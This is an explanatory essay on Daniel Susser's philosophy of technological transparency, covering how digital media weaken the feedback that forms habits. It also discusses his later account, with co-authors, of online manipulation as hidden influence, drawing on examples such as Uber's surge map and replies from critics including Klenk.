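# Daniel Susser's "Transparent Media and the Development of Digital Habits"

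## Habits and tools that go unnoticed: the ideas behind the essay

*Transparent Media and the Development of Digital Habits* (2017) is an essay by the philosopher Daniel Susser about how people form habits when they act through computers, phones and websites. People learn much about how to act well by noticing the effects of their actions. A driver who turns the wheel too far feels the car lurch and learns how much force will steady it. Digital media give less of this feedback, because their designers want users to attend to the message or the purchase and forget the software. Susser therefore asks how people learn to act well through media designed not to give them this feedback.

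The essay is chapter 2 (pages 27 to 44) of *Postphenomenology and Media*, which Yoni Van den Eede, Stacey Irwin and Galit Wellner edited for Lexington Books. Postphenomenology is the school of philosophy that Don Ihde founded to study how technologies shape people's experience of the world, and the contributors apply it to digital media. Susser also has a practical aim, arguing in the abstract that good laws and policies alone will not secure privacy, civility and fairness online, and that people also need habits that dispose them to act well toward themselves and others.

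### Habits and the feedback that forms them

Susser uses "habit" to mean roughly what Aristotle called a *hexis*, an ingrained disposition to act in a certain way, which a person acquires over time and draws on without deliberating. People get to the bathroom in the morning and find the toothbrush without thinking about it, which leaves their attention free for the day's work or the weather report. Susser takes from Hobbes the point that repetition makes an action easier, and adds that rewards incline people to repeat an action and punishments discourage them from it. A "good" habit, in this usage, may be morally good or merely good for the person who has it.

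Other people deliberately provide some of the rewards and punishments. Parents tell children to sit up straight, and teachers make students rewrite their essays. Aristotle thought people needed this early training in good habits to listen properly to discussions of what is beautiful and just. The other rewards and punishments come through trial and error, as when a child pulls a friend's hair and waits to see whether the friend pulls back. Susser's argument mostly concerns trial and error, which works only if people's surroundings let them notice the results.

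For Susser, this learning is bodily. Drivers retain the feedback from earlier lurches of the car as a readiness to respond, and do not review each one before they turn the wheel. The French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty called such readiness "knowledge in the hands". He wrote that he knew his own flat by having its main distances and directions in his hands and legs, and that a set of mental images would not have served the same purpose. The American pragmatist John Dewey compared habits to breathing and digestion. Lungs need air to work, and Dewey thought speech and honesty also depend on an environment, so a habit belongs to the surroundings as much as to the person. Susser's discussion of habit relies on this claim more than any other. If it is right, people who move much of their lives onto screens can expect their habits to change, even if their characters and intentions stay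 the same.

Kant held that habit deprives even good actions of their moral worth, because acting freely requires deliberating and following rational law, and habit skips the deliberation. Dewey worried that bad habits control people, making them do things they are ashamed of and overriding their conscious decisions. Susser gives the example of someone who leaves the tap running while brushing their teeth, decides on reflection to stop, and does it again the next morning. The example fits a little awkwardly with Susser's contrast between a physical world that pushes back and a digital one that does not, since nothing in a bathroom lets a person feel the waste. Physical surroundings also hide some effects of an action, so the difference Susser describes is probably one of degree.

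It is also unclear how much the word "habit" can cover. Brey (2000), in *Technology and Embodiment in Ihde and Merleau-Ponty*, follows Hubert Dreyfus, an interpreter of both Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, in preferring "skill" as the translation of Merleau-Ponty's French term, *habitude*. Typing is a skill in hitting the keys, and people can learn it just from the letters that appear on the page. They cannot learn courtesy that way, because it concerns what they are inclined to write. Susser treats both as habits but cites little psychology to show that they form in the same way. In a note, he cites Charles Duhigg's popular book *The Power of Habit* for research showing that the brain is less active during habitual activities than during new ones. This research supports the claim that habits save attention, which few people would dispute, but it does not bear on whether people learn civility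 as they learn to steer.

### Two meanings of "transparent"

Technological transparency, which Susser also calls "withdrawal", is the tendency of a tool to drop out of its user's attention once it works and is familiar. The opposite is opacity, in which the user notices the tool itself. Susser's sense of "transparent" is nearly the reverse of the one used in politics and policy, where a transparent institution lets outsiders see how it works.

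The idea goes back to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's discussion of a hammer in *Being and Time*. Heidegger wrote that people who stare at a hammer understand it less well than people who pick it up and use it. A hammer is essentially something "in-order-to", meaning that it exists for a job, and its user cares about the job. While the hammering goes well, the user attends to the work, and the tool must, in Heidegger's word, "withdraw". He called this way of encountering a tool "readiness-to-hand". He thought that practical activity has its own kind of sight, which takes in the whole task rather than fixing on a single object, so the user does not act blindly.

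When a tool fails, its user notices it again. A carpenter whose hammer will not drive the nail has to look at the hammer and work out what is wrong, but still sees it as a tool rather than a lump of metal and wood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* gives a similar example of a driver with a punctured tire, who encounters damaged equipment and an interrupted journey rather than a quantity of rubber with a measurable mass.

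Susser takes a more recent case from the philosopher Robert Rosenberger. A practised computer user works without paying attention to the keyboard, mouse or screen. When a webpage loads slowly, the user notices the keyboard, icons and buttons again, and becomes aware of sitting at a computer and being unable to do much with it. The delay also breaks the user's concentration, and they may forget what they were searching for. Susser concludes that transparency is both a product of effective tool use and a precondition of it. People stop noticing tools that work, and the tools have to stay unnoticed for people to get anything done with them. This is why Susser cannot simply recommend that designers make everything noticeable, and why Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who wrote on design, could argue that good technology should be invisible.

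A technology can be transparent in one sense of the word without being transparent in the other. Wheeler, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, points out that a technician may fully understand a device that takes up all of its user's attention, and that a user may stop noticing a device whose inner workings remain impenetrable. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, distinguish seeing *into* a system from seeing *through* it. Busuioc et al. (2023), in *Reclaiming transparency*, are asking for the ability to see into systems when they call for "transparency as disclosure" in the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. A phone that its owner uses all day without a thought is transparent in Susser's sense even if its maker discloses nothing about it. "Disclosure" is the better word for the policy sense because it avoids confusing the two.

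Writers who agree that technology goes unnoticed disagree about what people miss. Susser draws here on a survey by Van den Eede. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan thought that people miss the form of a medium, meaning which senses it engages and how, and that this form affects them more than any content does. The sociologist Bruno Latour thought that they miss the circumstances in which people developed a technology and the moral and political values that shaped its design. Susser focuses instead on the effects of what users themselves do. A user could know all about the history of a messaging program and the politics of its design and still not notice what a particular message did to the person who received it.

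### Ihde's four relations

Susser turns to Ihde for a systematic account of technological transparency. Ihde drew on phenomenology (the philosophical study of lived experience) and American pragmatism. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls his four types of relation between people and technologies the backbone of postphenomenology.

In an *embodiment relation*, a person uses a technology as an extension of the body. People who wear eyeglasses, for example, look through the lenses and rarely at them. In a *hermeneutic relation*, a person reads a technology that represents the world, as when someone checks a thermometer to see how cold it is outside. In an *alterity relation*, a person treats a technology as another person, or nearly so; Susser's example is asking a question of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. *Background relations* are with technologies that run out of sight,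 such as air conditioning. Later writers have added to the list. Lewis, in *Technology, Media Literacy, and the Human Subject*, mentions Peter-Paul Verbeek's "cyborg" relation and a "writing" relation from Wellner, one of the editors of the 2017 collection.

Susser concentrates on embodiment and hermeneutic relations. Computers involve both, since people come to use the keyboard and mouse almost as parts of their bodies and learn to read the files, folders and windows on the screen. Susser discusses alterity and background relations only briefly, but thinks the argument may extend to them and mentions the sensors that builders had begun to embed in homes and streets.

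### Why feedback lets a tool recede

A blind person with a new cane feels a stick pressing against the palm. With practice, the person uses the same pressures to feel the kerb at the far end of the cane. The person can stop noticing the cane because it transmits the resistance of the ground reliably enough to guide their walking. Ihde makes the same point about the mechanical arms that technicians use to handle radioactive material from behind a shield. The arms have to give the operator a delicate sense of touch, and the better they do so, the less the operator notices them. By contrast, dirt on eyeglasses blocks the light, so the wearer notices the glasses.

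A thermometer connects its user to the world indirectly. Someone who looks at one through the window sees a dial and numbers but doesn't feel the cold. Yet a practised reader knows at once that it is cold, much as a fluent reader takes in the meaning of a sentence without studying the letters. Ihde calls this "hermeneutic transparency". It requires accurate readings, and it can never be as complete as the transparency of eyeglasses, because the display has to stay visible to be read.

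Susser generalizes from these cases that tools recede when people perceive the effects of their actions on the world instead of on the tool. This rule fits the cane well but the thermometer less well, because reading a thermometer has no effect on the weather. The thermometer supplies information, whereas trial and error requires a response to something a person has done. Susser calls both "feedback", but readers have to distinguish them, because people can learn which of their actions to repeat only from a response.

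Brey's paper, which appeared seventeen years before the essay, raises a difficulty for Susser's rule. Brey argues that Ihde treats embodiment too much as a matter of perception and overlooks tools and other objects that people embody in order to move or act. One of Merleau-Ponty's examples is a woman who wears a hat with a long feather and keeps it clear of anything that might break it. She senses where the feather is, as she senses where her hand is, but she learns nothing about the room from it. Brey adds the airbrush, which does not touch the canvas and so gives the painter none of the pressure that a paintbrush gives. Susser could reply that the painter still sees the paint land, but the hat is harder to explain. It suggests that an object can become second nature with very little feedback, and if so, Susser's rule is too strong. The worry about digital media would remain and might even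 be stronger, because a device could then recede from attention without keeping its user in close touch with the world.

### Partial transparency

Ihde also denies that any tool disappears completely, because people use technologies to change their experience. They wear eyeglasses because eyeglasses change what they see, and a thermometer that did not turn the feel of the air into a number would be useless. Ihde therefore thinks it is contradictory to want a technology that gives its user new powers but changes nothing about the user's experience. Wheeler and his co-author Cappuccio reached a related conclusion about Heidegger's hammer. They argued that wholly transparent tool use is something of an ideal, because skilled activity almost never runs perfectly smoothly and some awareness of one's own moving body always remains.

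The changes follow a pattern that Ihde calls a "magnification/reduction structure". Every technology makes some aspects of the world more noticeable and others less so. Eyeglasses sharpen what is straight ahead but make the wearer less sensitive to the edges of their vision. Hearing aids amplify the frequencies of human voices and damp the noise of wind and construction work. Susser's later argument about "selective feedback" depends on this structure. If people form habits by noticing the effects of their actions, then the effects a device makes less noticeable will have less influence on the habits they form while using it.

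Even a slight reduction can matter. Ihde compares a watch with hands to a digital watch. On the watch with hands, a traveller waiting for a train can see the ten minutes that remain as a distance between the pointers. On the digital watch, the traveller sees only a number and has to calculate the ten minutes. Both watches may keep perfect time, and the traveller may read either without thinking about the watch. But the traveller with the digital watch no longer sees the wait itself, and would have to learn to judge it from the numbers.

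## Susser's argument that digital media starve habits of feedback

A digital watch at least lets the traveller work out the wait. Susser is more concerned with effects that users of digital media have no reason to look for, because nothing on the screen suggests that they have occurred. The argument about them has three premises:

1. People form good habits by acting and noticing the effects.
2. A transparent tool gives its user feedback about the task and very little about the tool.
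3. Using a digital device has many effects inside the device, and some of them matter a great deal to the user or to other people.

Susser concludes that the habits people form while using digital devices respond to what people get done through the device, but not to what happens inside it. He calls these habits "partially blind".

A user's actions have *internal effects*, which occur inside the device, and *external effects*, which are all the others. Words appearing on a screen count as external because they are what the user is working on. The argument does not depend on anyone else influencing the user, a possibility Susser took up only in later papers.

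### Hammer, typewriter and computer

A carpenter driving a nail feels the nail through the hammer. Slight resistance means the nail has gone only into sheetrock, and stronger resistance means it has hit a stud. The carpenter ignores the hammer and misses nothing, because nothing of interest happens inside a piece of metal and wood.

On a mechanical typewriter, typists feel the typebars strike the page and see the letters appear. Each keystroke also moves gears and levers in a machine with hundreds of parts, but typists notice almost none of this while the machine works.

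A computer user also feels the keys and sees letters appear. But between the two, the computer turns the keystroke into a signal, stores and processes it as data, and passes the data through many layers of software that record and alter it. The user sees only the last stage of this process, the letter on the screen.

Susser attributes the difference between typewriters and computers mainly to the computer's greater complexity. A note in the essay suggests a better explanation. A typist who crosses two typebars by typing too fast notices the machine at once. On a typewriter, internal effects that matter to the typist usually spoil the typing, but on a computer they may not. A document can look perfect while the computer sends a copy of every word to a stranger.

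### The attachment and the update

Suppose a user opens an attachment to an email that seems to come from a colleague, and a virus installs itself without any visible sign. The virus includes a keystroke logger, which intercepts everything the user types before it reaches the document and sends it to the virus's author. The intercepted text may include the password to a bank account or a discussion of an employer's trade secrets. The letters still appear on the screen as usual, so the user does not know that anything is wrong and, more importantly for Susser, does not feel it. Nothing discourages the user from opening the next attachment just as carelessly.

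Good behaviour can go unrewarded in the same way. A user who installs a software update has a safer and more reliable computer, but cannot perceive the break-ins and crashes it prevents. Susser thinks this is why most people neglect updates, though he cites no evidence. The problem may be worse than he suggests, because an update often makes people wait and restart the machine, so the feedback they do notice is a small punishment for updating.

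*Habits and the electronic herd* (Anderson and Wood, 2020), a review of psychological research on social media use, describes a study in which college students received a Facebook friend request from a fake profile and, two weeks later, a request from the same profile for personal information. Students who used Facebook habitually were deceived more often than the others, even if they were very worried about privacy. This fits Susser's view that people need good habits as well as good intentions. But the study does not show that a lack of feedback produced the bad habit, because it compared students with heavier and lighter habits of use and did not vary what they could notice.

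### Selective feedback

Susser then extends the argument to external effects. Digital media give *selective feedback* on these, showing a user some effects of an action and leaving out others. This is Ihde's pattern of magnification and reduction applied to the results of people's actions.

When two family members argue face to face and one brings up a painful episode from the other's past, the speaker might see the other person look away or hear their voice drop. That may be enough to stop the speaker from going on. It may also have a lasting effect, making the speaker a little less inclined to say such a thing in the next argument.

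If the same argument takes place by text message, the sender of the hurtful sentence has to wait for a reply, which might be angry or brief, or might never come. A brief reply could mean that the other person is hurt, bored or busy. The sender has to interpret it using only what the other person chose to write, and may learn that the message was unwelcome but not how much it hurt. Susser considers the loss of unintended reactions the most serious, because they often reveal more than the words people choose.

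Susser distinguishes three kinds of digital habit that suffer from missing feedback. *Self-regarding* habits, such as protecting one's own privacy, mostly benefit the person who has them. *Other-regarding* habits, such as being civil in a comments section, benefit other people. *Technology-regarding* habits, such as installing updates, keep the tools in good order. The kinds overlap, since an update also protects the computer's owner, and a stolen password can harm its owner's employer. Internal effects matter most to self-regarding and technology-regarding habits, while missing facial expressions and tones of voice matter most to other-regarding ones, so we can learn little about updates from evidence about rudeness online.

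### Delayed harms in the physical world

Susser contrasts digital media with a physical world that "constantly pushes back against us". The running tap discussed earlier is one reason to think this contrast is too sharp. People who don't wash their hands may also fall ill days later, with nothing to connect the illness to their unwashed hands, and drivers never feel the harm their exhaust does to other people's lungs.

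Research on habit suggests that the timing of feedback matters. According to Anderson and Wood's review, dopamine, a brain chemical released in response to rewards, helps to tie an action to the setting in which it occurs, but its effect lasts a few seconds at most, so later rewards do little to build a habit. They cite a study in which messages thanking people for remembering to use an app had little effect on the habit of using it. If punishments work in the same way, which the review does not establish, someone who finds their bank account empty a month after opening an attachment will know to be more careful in future but may not form a new habit. Susser comes close to admitting this when he writes that the keystroke logger gives no feedback "at least until much later". It might therefore be more useful to distinguish effects that people notice promptly from effects that they notice late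 or never, since physical and digital surroundings produce both.

Susser can accept this and keep the conclusion, which requires only that digital media hide important effects, no matter how many the physical world also hides. People also learn from others how to deal with slow physical harms. Most wash their hands because someone taught them to, and Susser says in passing that people should be taught good digital habits too. But Susser would have to give up the suggestion that making digital media more like the physical world would be enough.

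### Likes and notifications

Social media users also receive a great deal of feedback, much of it quick, through likes, comments, follower counts and notifications. Anderson and Wood treat these as rewards that form habits of use. Someone who is repeatedly rewarded for opening an app comes to associate opening it with a setting, such as a bus ride or a feeling of boredom, and eventually the setting alone prompts them to open it. Unpredictable rewards build habits more readily than expected ones, and a feed supplies them by scattering interesting posts among dull ones. In Anderson and Wood's own surveys, people who posted more often also reported posting more automatically, with correlations of 0.46 on Twitter and 0.50 on Facebook.

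Records of people's posts support the same conclusion. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts to test whether people learn from likes much as laboratory animals learn from food. Their model described Instagram posting well. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, examined 684,943 posts by 2,696 Twitter users to test whether habit also plays a part. They compared seven models of what determines how long a person waits before posting again. Some models based the wait on recent likes, others on the person's own recent pace of posting, and two on both.

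The models that combined likes and habit fitted best. People tended to post again sooner after a post received more likes than their recent posts had led them to expect. The effect was small, but it did not appear in data the researchers simulated from models without reward learning. Frequent posters relied more on habit. In one version of the model, they also adjusted less when likes fell short of expectations. The participants had volunteered through a website about happiness, so they may not be typical of Twitter users.

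None of these researchers was writing about Susser, but their results support his first premise, since feedback does change how often people post. The results also suggest that a simple shortage of feedback is the wrong diagnosis. If someone posts a cruel joke about an acquaintance, and two hundred onlookers like it while the acquaintance says nothing, the joke's author has plenty of feedback, all of it encouraging. That feedback would teach the author to be cruel, which is worse than forming a blind habit.

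Susser's account of selective feedback can include this case, because likes are the kind of deliberate, graphical response that Susser says social media favour over unintended ones. But Susser writes mostly about the feedback that is missing and says little about what people learn from the feedback that remains. The posting studies don't settle that either, because they measure when people post, not whether they become kinder or ruder.

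Feedback may also matter less over time. Anderson and Wood argue that once a habit is strong, familiar cues trigger it largely regardless of what the person now wants. They tested this with a change Facebook made in July 2008, which let people see wall posts more easily through their friends' feeds. Using 53,208 posts by 9,469 users, they compared the month before the change with the month after. Occasional posters sped up, but people who had posted more than 95 times in the previous six months slowed down. Anderson and Wood take this slowdown as a sign that the new design had disrupted an automatic routine. The evidence is rather weak, since a person with 500 earlier posts slowed by only about 6.5 seconds on average, and unusually heavy posters might have returned toward a normal pace anyway. Still, if they are right about cues, Susser's first premise describes how habits begin better than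 how they persist, and new feedback may do little for people whose habits are already established.

### Do missing cues make people hostile?

Susser suggests that kindness and civility are rarer online than they should be because people cannot see how they affect one another. The best experimental support comes from Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012), *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*. They had 142 people discuss a dilemma in pairs by online chat, and varied whether the partners were anonymous, could see each other, and made eye contact. Lack of eye contact contributed most to hostile behaviour. According to Scientific American, participants were twice as likely to be hostile when their eyes were hidden, and those who kept eye contact rarely made threats even if they were anonymous. This supports Susser's claim that seeing someone's reaction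 can make people stop what they are doing. The experiment does not test his claim that they also learn from the reaction, which would require following the same people into later conversations.

People put some of the missing cues back into text. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Kumar and Jaidka (2026) showed posts to 513 users of X (formerly Twitter). Each post's author had labelled it with an emotion, and some posts kept their emoji, stretched spellings and expressive punctuation while others had them removed. Readers identified the emotion more accurately when the cues were there, so text conveys more feeling than Susser allows. But the cues did not help with sarcastic posts, and sarcasm is common in the kind of political quarrel that worries Susser. Writers also have to type these cues on purpose, so an emoji may show that someone wants to seem amused, but it cannot reveal a feeling involuntarily,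 as a blush can.

The largest recent study is harder to reconcile with the essay. In *Social media users experience more political hostility*, Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries. In every country, people who said they were hostile in political discussions online also said they were hostile face to face. People who were one standard deviation more hostile offline were, on average, 0.77 standard deviations more hostile online. Hostile people also tended to be willing to take risks for status. If habits depend on surroundings as much as on the person, as Dewey thought, one would expect more people to be courteous in person and rude online.

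The finding does not refute Susser. A strong association could appear even if everyone became somewhat ruder online, because the rudest people offline would still be the rudest online. The figures also rest on self-reports, and the researchers acknowledge that people may become hostile online first and carry it into the rest of their lives. *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, an earlier paper by Bor and Petersen (2022), distinguished three reasons why online discussions might seem worse: the setting may change how people behave, attract worse-behaved people, or distort people's impressions of how others behave. Susser's argument depends on the first. The survey gives more support to explanations based on the kind of person who joins in and the society they live in, since people in less democratic and more unequal countries reported more hostility.

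Conversations by text, without faces, can also go well. Bail, Hillygus, Volfovsky and other researchers paid American Republicans and Democrats to discuss a contentious issue anonymously with someone from the other party. The participants became less polarized than people who had written an essay on the same questions, and the effect was larger when the conversation was civil. The study shows that missing cues need not ruin a conversation, but it cannot show that they did no harm, because it compared the conversations with essay writing rather than with talking face to face.

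*Online disinhibition mediates the relationship between emotion regulation difficulties and uncivil communication* describes the psychologist John Suler's view that the weaker restraints of online life make some people abusive but lead others to confide more or help strangers. Susser's argument implies that people will be slow to learn which of their actions hurt, but not that they will mostly do hurtful things. To reach that second conclusion, Susser has to assume that people are less kind until the reactions of others correct them, as in the example of the child who pulls a friend's hair.

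### Aagaard on training good habits

The psychologist Jesper Aagaard is more hopeful about what users can do for themselves. Aagaard (2020), in *Beyond the rhetoric of tech addiction*, does not discuss Susser but draws on the same passages of Merleau-Ponty and Dewey. Aagaard mainly argues against the idea that ordinary users are addicts. If screens were "digital heroin", as one writer called them, it would make no sense to advise parents merely to limit them. Aagaard also objects that calling users addicts treats normal behaviour as a disease and implies that the only remedy is to abstain, whereas people can replace a bad habit with a better one.

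Aagaard keeps the word "habit" where Dreyfus preferred "skill" because a bad habit makes people do things they did not intend, whereas they use a skill when they want to. One student described getting to Facebook during class as "just F, A, and Enter". Typing this had become so automatic that the student could be on the site before deciding to go there.

Some students dealt with this by closing their laptops. This changed their surroundings so that fewer things triggered the habit, without requiring them to give up the machine or monitor every impulse. Aagaard takes this as an example of how people can cultivate better habits. Anderson and Wood similarly suggest that silencing a phone is easier to keep up than constant self-control. This answers part of Susser's worry, because people can improve a digital habit without waiting for designers to change the software.

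But the students could already feel their attention leave the lecture, and they wanted it back. Someone with a keystroke logger on their computer has no such warning, and neither does someone whose message hurt a friend who never mentioned it. Both have to learn about the effect some other way before they can rearrange anything. Susser allows for explicit teaching but does not describe it, and Aagaard concedes that the phenomenological account does not explain how to cultivate good habits. Aagaard also warns that attention to individual habits can distract from the companies that design their products to be habit-forming.

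## From unnoticed tools to manipulation as hidden influence

Susser's essay on habits hardly mentions companies that try to influence their users. By 2019 these companies had become one of Susser's main subjects, and Susser was using the idea that people stop noticing technology to help explain how companies manipulate them. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence and give three reasons why information technology makes it easier. Under the heading "Mediation", they repeat the essay's account of technological transparency and cite it in a note. People treat a phone or a website more like eyeglasses, which they put on and forget, than like a magnifying glass, which they pick up to look at something. The co-authors reason that if manipulation works by escaping people's awareness, then a technology that people see through is "already,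 in a real sense, hidden".

Susser makes the connection more bluntly in *Invisible Influence*, a conference paper from the same year, where he calls the unnoticed technology around us "a platform for manipulation".

### Surveillance and adaptive platforms

The other two reasons Susser and his colleagues give are surveillance and adaptive platforms. Would-be manipulators can use surveillance to find people's weaknesses. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about using teenagers' posts, pictures and activity to detect when they felt "stressed", "useless" or a "failure". Facebook denied offering tools for targeting advertisements at people in these states. Susser and his colleagues leave open whether it did, but have no doubt that the practice would be manipulative.

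Platforms give the manipulator a way to use this knowledge. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call the setting in which people choose, including the options and how they are presented, "choice architecture". In a cafeteria, for example, people tend to take whatever is at eye level, so a manager who puts the fruit there "nudges" customers toward it without forbidding anything. Susser asks what would happen if the cafeteria were arranged differently for each customer. That would be difficult with real shelves, but websites and apps routinely do it using data about each visitor. Susser calls the result an *adaptive choice architecture*.

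One of Susser's examples, from research by Marijn Sax and colleagues, is the fitness app Garmin Connect. When a user has walked less than usual, the app displays a graph of the decline beside a list of "10 Healthy Work Habits". One item on the list is an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme.

Surveillance and adaptive platforms explain how a company could find a person's weak points and act on them. The co-authors use mediation to explain why the person would not notice.

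### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Susser and colleagues imagine the manager of a car dealership who wants the sales staff to work late. The manager can persuade them by pointing out that shoppers stay out longer in summer or by offering overtime pay. The manager can also coerce them with a threat that leaves only one acceptable option. Either way, the staff know what the manager is doing and decide with that in mind. But if the manager threatens to fire them without the authority to do so, they are wrong about their options, and the manager has manipulated them. Besides lying, a manipulator can play on someone's guilt or present true information in a misleading way.

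The co-authors use two stories about martinis to argue that manipulation depends on whether the influence is hidden, not on whether it leads to a worse decision. In one, friends parade fine martinis in front of someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. The co-authors deny that this is manipulation, because the temptation is open. If the person cannot resist, the friends have coerced them. A person who could have resisted but drinks anyway has acted on a bad reason.

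In the other story, the person plans to spend the evening drinking. Different friends, who know that this person worries about gaining weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will probably see them, and the person decides not to drink. The co-authors call this manipulation, even though the decision is good by the person's own standards, because the person has unknowingly carried out the friends' plan. This verdict is open to doubt. The articles contain real reasons, which the person considers and accepts, and the friends hide only why they posted them, so some readers will think the friends were merely tactful.

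For the co-authors, the manipulator must also intend the influence to stay hidden. People know that many things affect their decisions without their noticing, and they do not feel that this makes the decisions someone else's. But they do not expect other people to interfere in secret, and the co-authors think they should be able to assume that nobody is.

A manipulator does not strictly have to exploit a weakness or target a particular person. Exploiting a weakness, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, is a way to influence people without their noticing. Targeting makes the influence more effective, because people differ in what they fear and want. A hidden influence that worked identically on everyone would still be manipulative, though the co-authors would worry about it less. They are not entirely consistent on this point, since their shorter paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*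 (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019), makes targeting and the exploitation of weaknesses part of the definition.

Susser and colleagues also think that an influence counts as manipulation only if it succeeds, just as a lie deceives someone only if that person comes to believe something false. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a hidden influence affected a particular decision, so Susser and colleagues mostly assess *manipulative practices*, meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people. Their main objection is that these practices undermine autonomy, a person's capacity to act for reasons they recognise as their own. Manipulation therefore does some harm even when it leaves people healthier or richer, although a large enough benefit may justify it.

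### Uber's map and Uber's queue

Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors, so it relies on its app to influence when and where they work. It raises fares when many passengers want rides and few drivers are available, a practice it calls surge pricing. Susser quotes an account by Ryan Calo and Alex Rosenblat of the map that shows drivers where fares are surging. The map originally gave exact surge prices along with colours: yellow for rising demand, orange for a surge that might come soon and red for a surge under way. In October 2015 Uber removed the prices but kept the colours.

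Drivers had learned to head for the red areas when they could see what the trip would pay. After the change, the colours could still draw them there, but drivers could no longer see how much extra they would earn. Susser concludes that Uber accustomed drivers to one choice architecture and then altered it to take advantage of their old habits. In the terms of the 2017 essay, Uber changed the feedback after the habit had formed.

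The essay also suggests why such a trick might wear off. A driver who reaches a red area and earns an ordinary fare finds out the same evening, and a few disappointing trips should weaken the habit. Uber also didn't hide the change, since anyone could see that the prices were gone. Susser and colleagues have a stronger objection to the map, which is that it mixes current demand with predicted demand. A driver may be unable to tell which one a coloured area represents.

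The co-authors are more lenient about Uber's automatic queue, which lines up the next ride before the current one ends and so makes refusing slightly harder than accepting. Drivers can switch the queue off, but it is on by default and returns after breaks. The co-authors say it is not obviously manipulative, because drivers probably understand what is happening and feel pressured rather than tricked. They say the same of messages telling drivers who try to log off that they are, for example, $10 short of earning $330. They would call the messages manipulative if Uber secretly matched these goals to the bills a driver had to pay.

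### From an unnoticed device to a hidden influence

Not noticing a device is different from not knowing that someone is using it to influence you, and either can happen without the other. A driver who stopped noticing the phone on the dashboard years ago may still fully understand the queue, while another may study the map closely and misread it. Similarly, the Garmin user looks straight at the advertisement and mistakes it for advice.

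The definition of hidden influence in Susser and colleagues' shorter paper widens the gap. They call an influence hidden if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. Eyeglasses meet only the first condition, because the wearer can notice them at any moment by thinking about them. The same is true of a phone, but its owner cannot easily discover how a company uses the data it collects, and paying more attention to the phone would not help.

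Designers also usually make tools unobtrusive because, as Norman said, people find them easier to use. Doing so for that reason involves no plan to influence what anyone does with the tools.

The co-authors partly allow for this when they make the modest claim that familiarity with technology leaves the influences it carries "often hidden, and thus potentially manipulative". But Susser also says in *Invisible Influence* that these influences are "largely hidden" because of how people experience technology, which does not follow from familiarity alone.

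The argument needs more premises. The co-authors supply the material for them in different places but do not set them out as steps, so this is a reconstruction. Using a device sends a company data about the user, which is one of the internal effects that users do not perceive. The company uses the data to tailor what each person sees. Because people see only their own version, even a careful look at the screen will not reveal the tailoring. The company also intends users not to realise what it is doing or why. Together these premises describe a hidden influence in the co-authors' sense. Technological transparency still contributes, since people absorbed in a task are less likely to ask why they are seeing a particular offer.

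The premise about intention is the hardest to establish. Suppose a program tries thousands of versions of a page and keeps whichever sells most. It might reach people at their weakest moments without any employee planning it. Susser points out that large teams build these systems, and that perhaps no single member feels responsible for the effects. For the same reason, it may be hard to find anyone who intended the influence to be hidden. The co-authors could say that the company had the necessary intention when it chose to use the program, but they would have to explain why wanting more sales amounts to wanting to hide something.

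### Must manipulation be hidden?

Several philosophers think people can manipulate one another openly. Robert Noggle's example is Satan tempting Christ during his fast in the wilderness. Moti Gorin describes an employee who wants to beat a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to a promotion and openly tries to get the colleague to start drinking again. In Anne Barnhill's more ordinary example, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. He tells her repeatedly over a weekend that her parents will be "sick with fear". Janice can see exactly what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels.

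Susser and colleagues answer, as they did in the first martini story, that someone who cannot resist an open influence has been coerced, while someone who can resist but gives in has acted on bad reasons. This does not fit Janice well. Her father neither threatens her nor takes away her other options, so it is odd to say he coerces her. He also does more than give her a reason to weigh, since he keeps repeating himself to make her feel guilty. In the shorter paper, Susser and colleagues suggest that people who apply such pressure are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. That may be true of many real guilt trips, but Gorin's employee is not trying to hide anything.

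Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too vague. He asks whether governments that put frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes the pictures work to avoid manipulating smokers. The co-authors reply that they need not, because an ordinary smoker can guess roughly why the picture is there and how it works. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers. This is a good answer about cigarettes, but it makes hiddenness depend on what people generally assume. If everyone came to assume that apps tailor their offers to each user's moods, the offers would become less hidden even if the companies changed nothing.

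Klenk (2021) offers the most developed alternative in *(Online) manipulation*, a direct reply to Susser and the co-authors. Suppose a car salesperson tries to exploit a buyer's pride and the buyer notices. Klenk argues that if manipulation has to be hidden, then no manipulation took place, even though the salesperson would have behaved the same way either way. Klenk thinks this view focuses on the victim's reaction when it should focus on the manipulator's conduct. It might also lead people to blame victims for not being alert enough, and governments to educate the public when they should be regulating companies.

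The co-authors can answer much of this. Nobody finds it strange that a liar fails to deceive a listener who knows the truth, and the liar is still dishonest. Similarly, the salesperson used a manipulative practice whether or not it worked. The co-authors also say that individuals cannot protect themselves against influences they are unaware of, and that regulation should start with the few powerful companies that control the tools.

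Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A person acts manipulatively by using some method to get others to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method reveals to those others any reasons they have for doing so. Klenk's example is Headspace, a meditation app that sends reminders. If the designers chose the reminders to show users that they have reason to meditate, the reminders are not manipulative. If the designers only wanted people to use the app more, the reminders are manipulative.

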